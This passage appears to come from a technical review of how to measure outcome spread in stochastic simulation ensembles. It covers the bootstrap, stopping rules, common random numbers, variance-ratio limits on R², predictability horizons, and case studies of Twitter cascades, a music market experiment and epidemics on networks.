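Estimates of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of an alliance if a certain war breaks out, use fewer copies because only those in which the condition occurs count. Lee and colleagues required at least 100 such copies, which gives a standard error of 0.05 for a probability near one half. In 174 of their 400 pairs of a question and a revealed fact, the fact changed the estimated probability by less than 0.03. When few copies meet the condition, a change that small could be due to chance.

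### The bootstrap

The formulas above require the outcome's distribution or its kurtosis. The *bootstrap* uses the copies themselves instead. A researcher with $N$ copies does the following.

1. Draw $N$ values at random from the $N$ outcomes, putting each back after drawing it, so that some values appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the standard deviation of the drawn values.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
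4. Sort the results and read off the values that cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5 per cent. These are the ends of a 95 per cent interval for the spread.

The five copies of the walk ended at 4, 16, 6, 12 and 2. Drawing five values from these with replacement might give 16, 4, 4, 12 and 6, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The next draw might give 2, 2, 16, 12 and 6, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The variation among thousands of these standard deviations approximates the variation among thousands of fresh ensembles, without another run of the simulation. The same method works for a median or for the ratio of two spreads, with no extra theory. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* uses 5,000 draws for each bootstrap interval in its smaller analyses, and 99 per cent intervals instead of 95.

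The bootstrap can only reuse results it already has. If an event happened in none of 100 copies, it happens in none of the draws, and the interval runs from zero to zero, whereas the rule of $3/n$ allows a probability of up to 0.03. The bootstrap also underestimates variance when the ensemble is small. The five copies have a variance of 34, but the draws from them have an average variance of 27.2, so the whole interval is too low. With 100 copies this shortfall is only 1 per cent of the variance, but the draws still leave out any long tail that the copies missed.

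### Rules for when to stop

Researchers often choose the number of runs without any calculation. More than a third of the papers that Ritter and colleagues reviewed did not report the number, and several others had 20 runs or fewer. The only reasons they found for choosing a particular number were to match the number of human subjects and to get stable performance.

"Stable" has a more precise meaning in GAMA, an open-source platform for simulating many interacting individuals. Its tool calculates the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, for two runs, then for three, and so on. According to GAMA's *Stochastic Analysis*, the tool reports the smallest number of runs after which one more lowers the coefficient by no more than a threshold, such as 1 per cent. The tutorial does this for 100 combinations of parameters with 25 runs each, and cautions that the results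 do not give one number of runs that suits everything.

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose a stricter stopping rule for general use. A researcher starts with at least 30 runs, then adds one at a time, dividing the variance by the mean after each. She stops when a fixed number of consecutive changes in this ratio are all smaller than a threshold she chose in advance. Lofgren and colleagues accept that the threshold is arbitrary and compare it to the 5 per cent convention in statistical tests. They also hold that further runs add no insight once the rule is satisfied.

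That last claim is wrong because an estimate of the spread can be stable and still inaccurate. A new copy that lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean changes the spread of $N$ copies by a fraction of about $(z^2-1)/(2N)$. For a normal outcome, the typical change is $0.7/N$, while the error of the spread is $0.7/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 copies, the next one changes the estimate by about 0.7 per cent, but the estimate is still typically 7 per cent off. The estimate stops changing because each new copy has little weight among so many. A copy exactly one standard deviation from the mean doesn't change it, so a rule that stops at the first small change can stop after almost any number of copies. Lofgren and colleagues require a series of small changes, which prevents these accidental stops but leaves the larger error.

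Neither ratio can be calculated for a walk that starts at zero, because both divide by the mean, which is zero. Variance divided by mean also depends on the units. An outbreak with a mean of 500 people and a standard deviation of 100 has a ratio of 20, but counted in thousands of people the ratio is 0.02, so the same threshold would stop the two calculations at very different points.

A more direct check is to run several ensembles of the same size and see how much their results differ. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) does this for a model of damaged cells, with 20 ensembles at each of five sizes (1, 5, 50, 100 and 300 runs), or 9,120 runs in all. These differences became small enough at 100 runs. This method measures the sampling error itself, but it takes many more runs than the researcher will finally use.

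#### Stopping at a chosen precision

Other rules set a precision first and add runs until they reach it. Byrne, in *How Many Times Should a Stochastic Model Be Run?*, recommends this for models of human thinking, and Python Health Data Science teaches it for simulations of hospitals and clinics. The researcher picks a width for the confidence interval around the mean,

$$\bar{y} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

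where $t$ is about 2 for 95 per cent confidence, and runs the simulation until the interval is narrow enough. Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, automated this for a well-known simulation of households in Arizona between the years 800 and 1350. Their program needed up to 600 runs for years of rapid growth and 20 for quiet ones, where an earlier study had averaged 15 runs throughout. Since the required number grows with the variance, the spread in the volatile years must have been at least five times as large.

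This rule gives a good estimate of the mean but not necessarily of the spread. The relative error of the spread depends on the number of copies and the shape of the outcome distribution, not on the size of the spread. In a quiet year, twenty copies leave a 16 per cent error in the spread even if the mean is known to within a fraction of a household.

*Review on Monte Carlo Simulation Stopping Rules* (Bicher, Wastian and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules on a simulated epidemic spreading over a grid of 400 cells, in which about one outbreak in twelve never took off. Bicher and colleagues ran the simulation a million times to get a nearly exact mean, then applied each rule 10,000 times. With a tolerance of two cells, the usual rule, which relies on the normal distribution, stopped after 178 runs on average. It should have missed the true mean by more than the tolerance in at most 500 cases,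 and it did so in 548. With a tolerance of one cell, it took 716 runs and missed in 510 cases. Bicher and colleagues count both results as failures, but chance alone would move these counts by about 22 either way, so only the 548 is evidence of a fault, and a small one. At the two-cell tolerance, a rule that holds for any distribution with a finite variance missed only once in 10,000 cases but needed 932 runs.

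A rule that stops when the variance looks small is most likely to stop too soon in the first few runs. If the first two runs end almost alike, the variance looks tiny and the rule stops at once. One recommendation is to make at least 100 runs before checking. Anyone measuring the spread has a further reason to follow it, because the rule tends to stop when the variance estimate is too low, so the reported spread tends to be too low as well.

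#### Enough runs to see a difference

Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, base the number of runs on *statistical power*, the probability that a test detects a real difference. They reviewed 69 articles with simulations of organisations and found that most had too little power, while some had far more than they needed. They recommend a power of at least 0.95 with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. At those levels, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the means of two versions of a simulation takes about 143 copies of each.

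Lofgren and colleagues object that anyone can make a difference significant by running the simulation longer, so significance means little. The objection holds when a researcher only reports that two versions differ, since two different programs almost always do. It is weaker when she decides beforehand how large a difference would matter and calculates the number of copies from that. Neither side addresses measuring the spread of outcomes from a single snapshot, where there is no difference to detect and only the precision of the estimate matters.

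### Shared random numbers

Comparisons between two versions of a world, such as an epidemic with and without a vaccine, can need far fewer copies if matching copies receive the same random numbers. For outcomes $A$ and $B$ of the two versions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

where the covariance measures how far the two outcomes rise and fall together. It is zero if the copies are independent. Shared random numbers make it positive, because the same luck pushes both versions in the same direction.

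With 40 steps to go in the walk, one walker uses a fair coin and a second uses a coin that comes up plus with probability 0.6. For each step, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. The first walker moves up if the number is below 0.5, and the second if it is below 0.6. If they share the same numbers, they move differently only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This happens in a tenth of the steps on average, and each time the second walker gains 2 on the first.

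The two walkers' end points have variances of 40 and 38.4. With separate random numbers, the difference between them has a variance of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 8.9. With shared random numbers, the covariance is 32, so the variance of the difference falls to $40 + 38.4 - 64 = 14.4$ and the standard deviation to 3.8. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 0.5, a researcher needs 314 pairs of copies with separate random numbers or 58 pairs with shared ones. Sharing makes the comparison more precise but does not change the spread of either walker's end points.

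Giving both versions the same seed isn't enough in larger simulations. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) illustrate why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* with a vaccine that does nothing. The program with the vaccine draws one extra number for each vaccinated person who is exposed, to decide whether the vaccine worked. Each extra draw shifts all later draws by one place, so a number that decided one person's recovery date now decides whether somebody else catches the disease. The two epidemics diverge although they are medically identical.

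Programmers have long reduced the problem by using separate random number sequences for different events, such as births and infections, but the numbers within each sequence can still stop matching between runs. Buffalo and colleagues compute each number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 exposes person 40 on day 9", so the event gets the same number regardless of what happened before it. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues match the draws by decision, person and time step in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). They built this method into Starsim, the epidemic software that Lee and colleagues use.

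Klein and colleagues compared matched random draws with the usual practice of reusing the seed. In a model of 100,000 people, they simulated a treatment for severe bleeding after childbirth. When 10 per cent of mothers received it, matched draws made the standard error of the number of deaths avoided 6.2 times smaller. The number of copies needed is proportional to the square of the standard error, so matched draws required 38 times fewer copies for the same precision. At 90 per cent coverage they required only three times fewer, because the treatment changed so many lives that the two simulations had less in common. For a vaccine, matched draws reduced the number of copies more than tenfold when 5 per cent of a simulated population received it, and by about 20 per cent when 90 per cent did.

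Matching also helps less over longer horizons. For estimates of the HIV infections avoided by a male circumcision programme, matched draws reduced the number of copies needed by a factor of 24 after 5 years, 2.3 after 20 and 1.4 after 50, by which time the programme had affected most of the simulated people. Without matching, many pairs of copies had more infections with the programme than without it. Very few matched pairs did, and in those the increase can be a real effect, because a person whom the programme saves may later start a chain of infections that would not otherwise have happened.

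## Putting the standard deviation on a scale

Even when a researcher runs enough copies to measure a spread precisely, she may not know whether it is large. A spread of 50 people is small for an epidemic that infects 100,000 and large for one that infects 60. The number also depends on the units, since 50 metres is 0.05 kilometres. To judge a spread, or to compare spreads from different simulations, she has to divide each one by a reference value in the same units.

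### Four yardsticks

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which GAMA's tool uses to decide when to stop adding runs. It suits counts, where zero means none. A standard deviation of 50 infections around a mean of 500 gives a coefficient of 10 per cent. The coefficient fails for the walk, whose mean is zero, and on a scale with an arbitrary zero it depends on where that zero is placed. A temperature forecast with a mean of 10 degrees Celsius and a standard deviation of 3 degrees has a coefficient of 30 per cent, but in kelvins the mean is 283 and the coefficient is about 1 per cent.

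For quantities with firm limits, such as a party's share of the vote, the standard deviation can be divided by half the range of possible outcomes. The result lies between 0 and 1 because a standard deviation is never more than half the range. But many simulations never come near their limits. The walk could end anywhere from −100 to 100, so its standard deviation is only 10 per cent of the maximum even at the start, when the forecaster knows nothing useful. Using the range that the copies cover is no better, because that range grows with the number of copies. For a normally distributed outcome, it is typically about 3.1 times the standard deviation with 10 copies and 6.5 times with 1,000.

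Weather forecasters often compare the spread with the *climatology*, the distribution of past observations for a given time of year. It represents a forecaster who knows only the calendar. The climatology comes from the real system, which is an advantage, but an invented city or a strategy game has no past records. The comparison also mixes real records with model output, so if the model varies much more than the world does, its spread can exceed the variation in the records even when knowing the starting state helps a great deal.

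The unconditional spread avoids this mismatch because it describes the same outcome in the same simulation, before anyone knows the state. If the spread at the snapshots is as large as the unconditional spread, knowing the state doesn't help predict the outcome, and if it falls to zero, the state determines the outcome.

### The best possible R²

Dividing the squared spread by the squared unconditional spread gives a ratio with a useful interpretation. Statisticians measure the success of a forecast by $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecast explains:

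$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

A perfect forecast has an $R^2$ of 1, and always forecasting the overall mean gives 0. Suppose a forecaster knows the state $S$ and turns it into a forecast $g(S)$. Her mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]-g(S))^2\big].$$

The first term comes from the outcome's distance from its own mean given the state, and the second from the forecast's distance from that mean. There is no cross term because, for any given state, the outcome's deviations above and below its mean cancel on average. The forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by forecasting the mean of the copies, but she can't do anything about the first. Therefore

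$$R^2 \le 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

and by the law of total variance the right-hand side is also $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the share of the variance that the state explains. The limit also holds for a forecaster who sees only part of the state, because her forecast can't use more information than the whole state contains.

For the walk, the limit on $R^2$ is $1 - 40/100 = 0.6$ after step 60 and 0.9 after step 90. A forecaster reaches this limit by predicting that the walker will end at its current position. If she instead extrapolates the trend, predicting that a walker at 6 after 60 steps will end at 10, she adds an avoidable error with a variance of 26.7, which lowers her $R^2$ after step 60 to 0.33.

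An $R^2$ can make the improvement in a forecast seem larger than it is. At an $R^2$ of 0.6, knowing the state reduces the typical error by 37 per cent, and at 0.5 by only 29 per cent.

The limit is an average over many snapshots, so it doesn't apply to each one. In the earlier example of a disease that may get a foothold in a town, the limit across all snapshots is $1 - 25{,}000/47{,}500 = 0.47$, even though the towns with a foothold are the hardest to forecast.

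### Potential predictability

Climate scientists call a very similar ratio *potential predictability*. *State-space modeling of intra-seasonal persistence in daily climate indices* (2018) credits Zwiers with formalising the idea in 1987. In the simplest version, a daily climate measurement is the sum of a signal that stays the same for a whole season and weather noise, in which each day resembles the day before. A forecaster might know the signal in advance but can't know the weather on a particular day months ahead, so the signal's share of the variance limits how accurate the forecast can be. With an ensemble, the mean of a very large number of copies takes the place of the signal.

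*Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) calls the term misleading. The paper studies the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern that shapes much of Europe's winter weather. *Jet Latitude Regimes and the Predictability of the North Atlantic Oscillation* (2019) prefers "model predictability", since the quantity measures how well the model predicts itself. The quantity limits forecasts of the real system only under the *perfect-model assumption* that the real system behaves like one more copy of the simulation.

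Climate scientists call it the signal-to-noise paradox when seasonal forecasts exceed this limit, as some do. Suppose the real winter has a predictable part with variance 1 and noise with variance 3. A model gets the pattern of the predictable part right but makes it half as strong, with variance 0.25, and has noise with variance 3.75. The total variance is 4 in both. The model's own ratio of predictable to total variance is 0.06, but doubling the deviations of its ensemble mean gives an $R^2$ of 0.25 against real winters. The ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.5 with reality and 0.25 with a single copy. The first correlation divided by the second is the *ratio of predictable components*. It is 2 here and would be 1 for a perfect model.

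### Estimating the ratio

To estimate the ratio, a researcher takes $m$ snapshots from separate runs and starts $n$ copies from each, with $n$ at least 2.

1. She computes the mean and the variance of the outcome for each snapshot.
2. She averages the $m$ variances and calls the result $W$.
3. She computes the variance of the $m$ means and calls it $B$.
4. She subtracts $W/n$ from $B$.
5. She divides the result by the sum of itself and $W$.

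In one formula, with $\rho$ for the ratio,

$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W/n}{B - W/n + W}.$$

The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because the mean of $n$ copies only estimates the true mean for that snapshot. The error in this estimate has variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)/n$, which makes the snapshots look more different from one another than they are. For the walk after step 10, with five copies per snapshot, the true means have a variance of 10, but the computed means have a variance of $10 + 90/5 = 28$. Without the correction, the ratio would be about $28/118 = 0.24$ instead of 0.10.

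Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, gives the same correction for any ensemble whose copies are interchangeable, and discusses what to do when $B - W/n$ is negative, which happens by chance when the state explains very little. Earlier studies and one standard software package replaced impossible values with the nearest possible one. Roberts recommends reporting them as evidence that the ensemble is too small to detect the signal. Setting every negative estimate to zero would also make the average of the ratio over many outcomes too high.

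The same noise can push other ratios down. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (Kouye and Mazo, 2022) considers the share of the variation in a simulation's expected outcome that comes from one uncertain input, such as an infection rate. The noise in the means inflates only the denominator of this ratio. If the noise has ten times the variance of the expected outcome, ten copies per setting give an estimate half as large as it should be.

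#### More snapshots or more copies

With a fixed number of runs, more copies per snapshot mean fewer snapshots. Medical statisticians have studied this choice because they face the same problem when they measure each patient several times to find out how reliable an instrument is. Their *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between patients, and its usual estimate is algebraically identical to the formula above. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give an approximation for its variance which, with snapshots in place of patients, reads

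$$\frac{2(1-\rho)^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]^2}{m\,n\,(n-1)}.$$

If the total number of runs $mn$ is fixed, the standard error of the estimated ratio is smallest at $n = 1 + 1/\rho$ copies, which is about 3 when the ratio is 0.6 and 11 when it is 0.1. The table shows this standard error for 3,000 runs.

| Snapshots | Copies of each | Error if the true ratio is 0.6 | Error if the true ratio is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
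| 1,500 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.025 |

The approximation assumes normal outcomes and the same spread at every snapshot, so for an epidemic the errors are only a rough guide. It also ignores the computation needed to reach a snapshot. For the walk, each new snapshot takes 60 steps and each copy takes 40, and accounting for this raises the best number of copies from three to four.

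Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, reach a similar conclusion under mild conditions. As the budget grows, the best number of copies per snapshot stays bounded and is often quite small, so additional runs should go into new snapshots. In most simulations within simulations, both numbers have to grow. For a typical problem of that kind, Kouye and Mazo cite a result that $T$ runs are best divided into roughly $T^{2/3}$ snapshots with $T^{1/3}$ copies each. The difference arises because a researcher estimating a variance can exactly subtract the noise in the means, but she can't do that when estimating, for example, the share of snapshots whose expected death toll exceeds 1,000.

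The best design depends on the purpose, because three copies are far too few to measure the spread at any one snapshot. Lee and colleagues ran 1,000 copies from each of eight strategy games because they needed accurate probabilities for every game. Those same eight games would give a poor estimate of the variance ratio. If the true value were 0.6, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.12, and running a million copies of each game would hardly reduce that error.

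#### Which snapshots to include

The ratio also depends on which snapshots the researcher collects. Suppose the walkers start at different positions with a standard deviation of 20, instead of all starting at zero. The spread after step 60 is still 6.3, but the unconditional variance is now $400 + 100 = 500$, so the ratio is 0.92 instead of 0.6. Each walk is no easier to forecast than before. The ratio is higher because the unconditional variance now includes uncertainty about where the walker started.

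Narrowing the collection lowers the ratio. If a researcher studies only towns where the disease has a foothold, every snapshot in the example is the same and the ratio drops from 0.47 to 0. For a strategy game, she has to decide whether the unknown state includes the map and the opponents or only the dice rolls since the start. Both choices are legitimate, but the resulting ratios measure different things.

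Martin and colleagues recommend $R^2$ partly because, unlike the raw spread, it has no units, so posts on Twitter can be compared with, say, people's life courses. But two simulations with the same ratio can differ in how uncertain their futures are and in how varied their snapshots are, so the spread and the unconditional spread are worth reporting alongside the ratio.

### The predictability horizon

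The ratio usually falls as the horizon grows. The *predictability horizon* is the horizon at which it falls to a chosen level. For the walk's position at step 100, a snapshot taken $h$ steps earlier has a ratio of $1 - h/100$, so the predictability horizon is 10 steps for a level of 0.9, 50 steps for 0.5 and 100 steps for zero. No property of the walk makes one of these levels the right choice.

Researchers in different fields use different thresholds for when a forecast stops being useful. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) studies the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics. It sets the forecast horizon at the point where the correlation between forecast and outcome first falls below 0.6, which corresponds to a variance ratio of 0.36. Under the perfect-model assumption, this horizon is about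 20 days in a simple statistical model and about 40 days in one of ECMWF's forecast models. *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (2026) uses a threshold of zero, so a forecast counts as useful if it is any better than the long-term distribution.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) sets the level at the smallest improvement that would justify the effort of building a forecasting model, but doesn't recommend a particular value. It advises listing all horizons above the level instead of looking for a single crossing. This makes sense for seasonal quantities, since next December's toy sales may be easier to forecast than next August's.

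Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, show how much the level matters with a simulation of forests near Freiburg in Germany. They compared simulated tree heights with forestry tables that sort stands into classes by productivity. With a tolerance of one class, the forecasts for Douglas fir were on average too far off from the start. With a tolerance of two classes, the forecasts for three of the five species stayed acceptable for all 65 years of the simulation.

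The predictability horizon also depends on the method of averaging. *Forecast error growth* (2024) distinguishes the horizon of the average forecast, found by averaging the errors and then locating the crossing, from the average horizon, found by locating each forecast's crossing and then averaging. The two differ because some forecasts stay good for an unusually long time. Wesselkamp and colleagues calculated both for a simple model of population growth with random growth rates, using 1,000 copies per forecast and the model's own long-run distribution as the benchmark. Averaging the scores first gave a limit of 22 generations, while averaging the individual limits gave 16. With medians instead of means, the results were 28 and 13.5. A single forecast from the first starting point reached its limit after 9 generations. All of these are defensible for the same model and level, so a predictability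 horizon is of little use without its definition.

Wesselkamp and colleagues describe a model's own predictability limit as an upper bound on how far ahead it can forecast. The signal-to-noise paradox is a reason to doubt this for any model that has not passed a test against real outcomes.

### The limit for posts on Twitter

Martin and colleagues used the variance ratio to ask how well anyone could predict a Twitter post's success before it spreads. They call the part of success that comes from stable properties of the post and its author "skill" and the rest "luck". If $Y$ is success and $S$ is those stable properties, luck's share of the variance is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and the best possible $R^2$ is one minus that share.

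Martin and colleagues built a network of 7 million users in which, as on Twitter, a few have enormous followings. A post spreads through it like a disease. Everyone who shares it has one chance to pass it on to each follower, with the same probability each time, and the cascade ends after the first round in which nobody new shares it. They define a post's quality as its *reproduction number*, the average number of people each sharer infects. They simulated 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 first users and 800 reproduction numbers, 8 billion in all, then weighted the results to match how often users with large and small followings post.

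When all posts had the same quality, the limit on $R^2$ was as high as 0.965 for low reproduction numbers, and 0.93 for reproduction numbers of 0.2 to 0.3, which match the real average cascade of about three people. A forecaster then has only the first user left to know, so cascade size depends almost entirely on who posts first. When quality varied by 15 per cent around an average reproduction number of 0.2, the limit fell to 0.60, although the forecaster still knew the exact quality of every post.

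This fall is surprising because more variation in the known starting points raised the ratio in the walker example. Martin and colleagues think the ratio fell probably because more contagious posts have larger and much less predictable cascades. In the simplest model of spread, in which each person infects a random number of others with average $R$, the variance of the total is $R/(1-R)^3$. That is 0.39 for $R = 0.2$ and 0.64 for $R = 0.26$. This increase is too small to explain the whole fall, so users with enormous followings presumably amplify the increase.

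A forecaster who has only an estimate of a post's quality does even worse. The earlier figures for this case, about 0.8 with an error of 20 per cent and below 0.6 with 30 per cent, apply when all posts have the same true quality. They would be lower if quality also varied.

For comparison, Martin and colleagues tried to predict real cascades. They collected 852 million posts with links from February 2015, trained a machine-learning model on the first three weeks and tested it on the last. Content alone gave an $R^2$ below 0.05, and basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average success of the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on a smaller set of 183 million posts with complete information. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information together. An earlier study had reached 0.34.

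Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what they achieved. Their simulation is weak evidence for this, because its limit is 0.93 or 0.60 depending on how much quality varies, and they had not measured that directly for real posts. The better evidence is that adding information about users and content hardly improved the forecasts, although they concede that somebody might still find information that does. They also point out that $R^2$ is sensitive to outliers. Fewer than 3 per cent of the real cascades reached ten retweets, so a few very large ones strongly affect the score.

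The limit applies to forecasts made before the post appears. A snapshot taken an hour later would include everyone who had already shared the post, so the ratio would on average be higher. Martin and colleagues call such forecasts "peeking" and leave them out because they don't help anyone decide what to post.

### Parallel worlds with real people

Ten years earlier, one of the same researchers, Duncan Watts, had helped run something close to an ensemble with real people. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In both, they randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who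 saw only the names of the songs and bands. They split the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

For each song, Salganik and colleagues took its share of all downloads in each of the eight worlds and calculated the average absolute difference over the 28 possible pairs of worlds:

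$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|,$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the market share of song $i$ in world $j$. The average of $u_i$ over the 48 songs is the unpredictability of the whole market. If every song did equally well in all worlds, it would be zero.

For a normal outcome, the average difference between two copies is about 1.13 times the standard deviation, so two copies of the walk from step 60 end about 7.1 apart on average. Rare extreme outcomes affect the average difference less than the standard deviation because it doesn't square the differences. If 5 per cent of outbreaks infect 1,000 people and the rest nobody, the standard deviation is 218, but the average difference between two outbreaks is 95. However, the average difference doesn't split into a part that the state explains and a part that the state doesn't explain, so it gives no limit on $R^2$.

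Salganik and colleagues also needed a baseline, because their worlds contained different people and would have differed somewhat even without social influence. They randomly split the independent group into two halves of about 700 people, measured the difference between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. The worlds with visible download counts differed from one another significantly more than these halves did. In the second experiment, the site also sorted the songs by popularity, which strengthened the social influence and made the outcomes even less predictable. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

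Which songs were hardest to predict depended on the scale. The best songs were the most unpredictable in market share, because a popular song has more downloads to gain or lose. Songs in the middle were the most unpredictable in rank, because many had similar shares and a few downloads could move one past several others.

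## Choosing what the copies have in common

The eight worlds of the music experiment started with the same songs and zero downloads, but had different visitors. If the visitors had also been the same, the worlds would presumably have differed less. In a simulation, the researcher decides what the copies share, and the spread of their outcomes depends on that decision.

Copies of the complete state measure how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows everything about the present. Real forecasters usually know much less. Lee and colleagues gave forecasters a written report on each game of Freeciv, a strategy game, at turn 60. The report left out the map and the technology each civilization was researching, both of which are in the saved game. When forecasting whether a civilization will discover University by turn 90, a reader of the report has to guess its current research, while every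 copy continues the same research.

### The uncertainty left by a report

The law of total variance also works when one considers only the states that are compatible with a report $r$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S) \mid r\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] \mid r\big).$$

Copies of a single state all start from the same place, so they can't be used to measure the second term, the variance of the expected outcome across compatible states.

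Suppose a report on an epidemic fits two states equally well. Copies of the first state end with 100 infections on average and copies of the second with 160, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case. Given only the report, the best forecast is 130. The variance within each state is 100, and the two means each lie 30 from 130, which adds 900. The total variance is 1,000, so the standard deviation given the report is about 32. A researcher who copies the true state finds a standard deviation of only 10, and her copies centre on 100 or 160 instead of 130.

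Missing information matters much less when it hardly changes the expected outcome. If the means are 100 and 110, the second term is only 25, and the standard deviation given the report is 11.2, which is 12 per cent above the spread.

The calculation also needs the probability of each state, because two states can fit a report equally well even when the simulation produces one far more often. If the first state is nine times as common as the second, the best forecast is 106, the second term is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 60^2 = 324$, and the standard deviation is 20.6.

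To measure the uncertainty given a report, a researcher can draw many compatible states according to their probabilities and run one copy from each. The standard deviation of these runs includes both terms. She needs several copies per state only if she wants to know how much each term contributes. Finding the states is difficult. Weather centres approximate them by varying today's measurements within their likely errors. A researcher with a small simulation can run it many times from the beginning and keep the runs that match the report, but fewer runs will match a more detailed report.

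Bindi, Braunstein and Dall'Asta (2016), in *Predicting epidemic evolution on contact networks from partial observations*, instead used belief propagation, which had already been used to trace outbreaks to their source. It works out how likely each person is to have caught the disease, and when, by passing probabilities along the links of the contact network. On random networks and one real contact network, it generally forecast better than direct sampling of simulated outbreaks. Its accuracy depended on whether the forecast was of, say, the outbreak's size or its end date, and on how many of the observed people had already caught the disease.

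### An epidemic with all or part of the state known

Holme and Takaguchi compared complete and partial knowledge to explain why real outbreaks are hard to forecast, even though in the standard models an outbreak that takes hold in a large population follows an almost fixed course. The main uncertainty in those models is whether the outbreak dies out at the very start.

The simulations used six kinds of network. In the first, people form a ring and each has contact with the two nearest people on each side, so two people are on average 313 links apart. The second is the same ring with about 50 of its 5,000 links redirected at random, which cuts the average distance to 37. In the third, everyone has four randomly chosen contacts. The other three imitate populations in which most people have few contacts and a handful have very many.

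An infectious person infects each susceptible neighbour at rate $\beta$ and recovers at rate 1, so the unit of time is the average infectious period. If $I$ people are infectious and $\Sigma$ links join an infectious person to a susceptible one, the next event is an infection with probability

$$P = \frac{\beta\Sigma}{\beta\Sigma + I},$$

and otherwise a recovery. The program then picks the link or the person at random.

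When the complete state was known, the standard deviation of the final size fell as the outbreak went on, roughly exponentially in most settings and faster in some. On the two ring-like networks with a very contagious disease, it fell slowly at first and then sharply. Holme and Takaguchi attribute the slow period to the time the disease needs to travel around the ring. On most networks the decline was slowest for diseases of intermediate contagiousness, probably because those outbreaks last longest. Less contagious diseases die out early, and more contagious ones soon run out of people to infect.

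These figures are averages over many outbreaks, and an outbreak that has died out counts as zero. The average can therefore fall even if the surviving outbreaks stay just as uncertain. If every surviving outbreak had a forecast spread of 200 people and half of the survivors died out in each unit of time, the average would go from 200 to 100 to 50. Health officials watching a surviving outbreak would still face an uncertainty of 200 people throughout.

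Holme and Takaguchi found that the final size of an outbreak becomes easier to forecast as the outbreak proceeds. Their abstract says that "the predictability decreases exponentially, or faster, with time", but the quantity that decreases is the standard deviation. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) repeats the error, describing the result as a rapid decay of predictability and recommending more surveillance to slow it down.

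They also measured the uncertainty about when the outbreak ends. It mostly fell too, but on several networks it stayed level for a while at intermediate contagiousness, even as forecasts of the final size improved. This makes sense because the last few cases add little to the total but determine when the outbreak ends. The program also understates the uncertainty about the end date, because after each event it moves the clock forward by the average waiting time, $1/(\beta\Sigma + I)$, instead of a random one, which would typically vary by as much as its average. This doesn't affect the final size, which depends only on the order of events.

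#### Knowing only the totals

Holme and Takaguchi studied a forecaster who knows only totals. They simulated 10,000 outbreaks on each of 1,000 networks, without restarting any from a saved state, and grouped those that had the same number of infectious people at the same time. The outbreaks in a group are in many different states, so the standard deviation within a group includes both terms of the formula.

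The number of infectious people was a poor guide in the middle of the epidemic, but the number of people ever infected, which never falls, was usually about as good as the complete state. It is a single number, while the complete state has 5,000 (a condition and an infection time for each of the 2,500 people). With this count, the second term of the formula was close to zero.

This forecaster still knows the contact network, how contagious the disease is, the exact count of cases and the time since the first infection. Holme and Takaguchi call knowing that time unrealistic. They suggest that real outbreaks may be hard to forecast partly because officials have only totals. But even with totals the uncertainty often fell very quickly, so they conclude that the standard model also underestimates how much real outbreaks vary.

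### Two targets for the same forecasts

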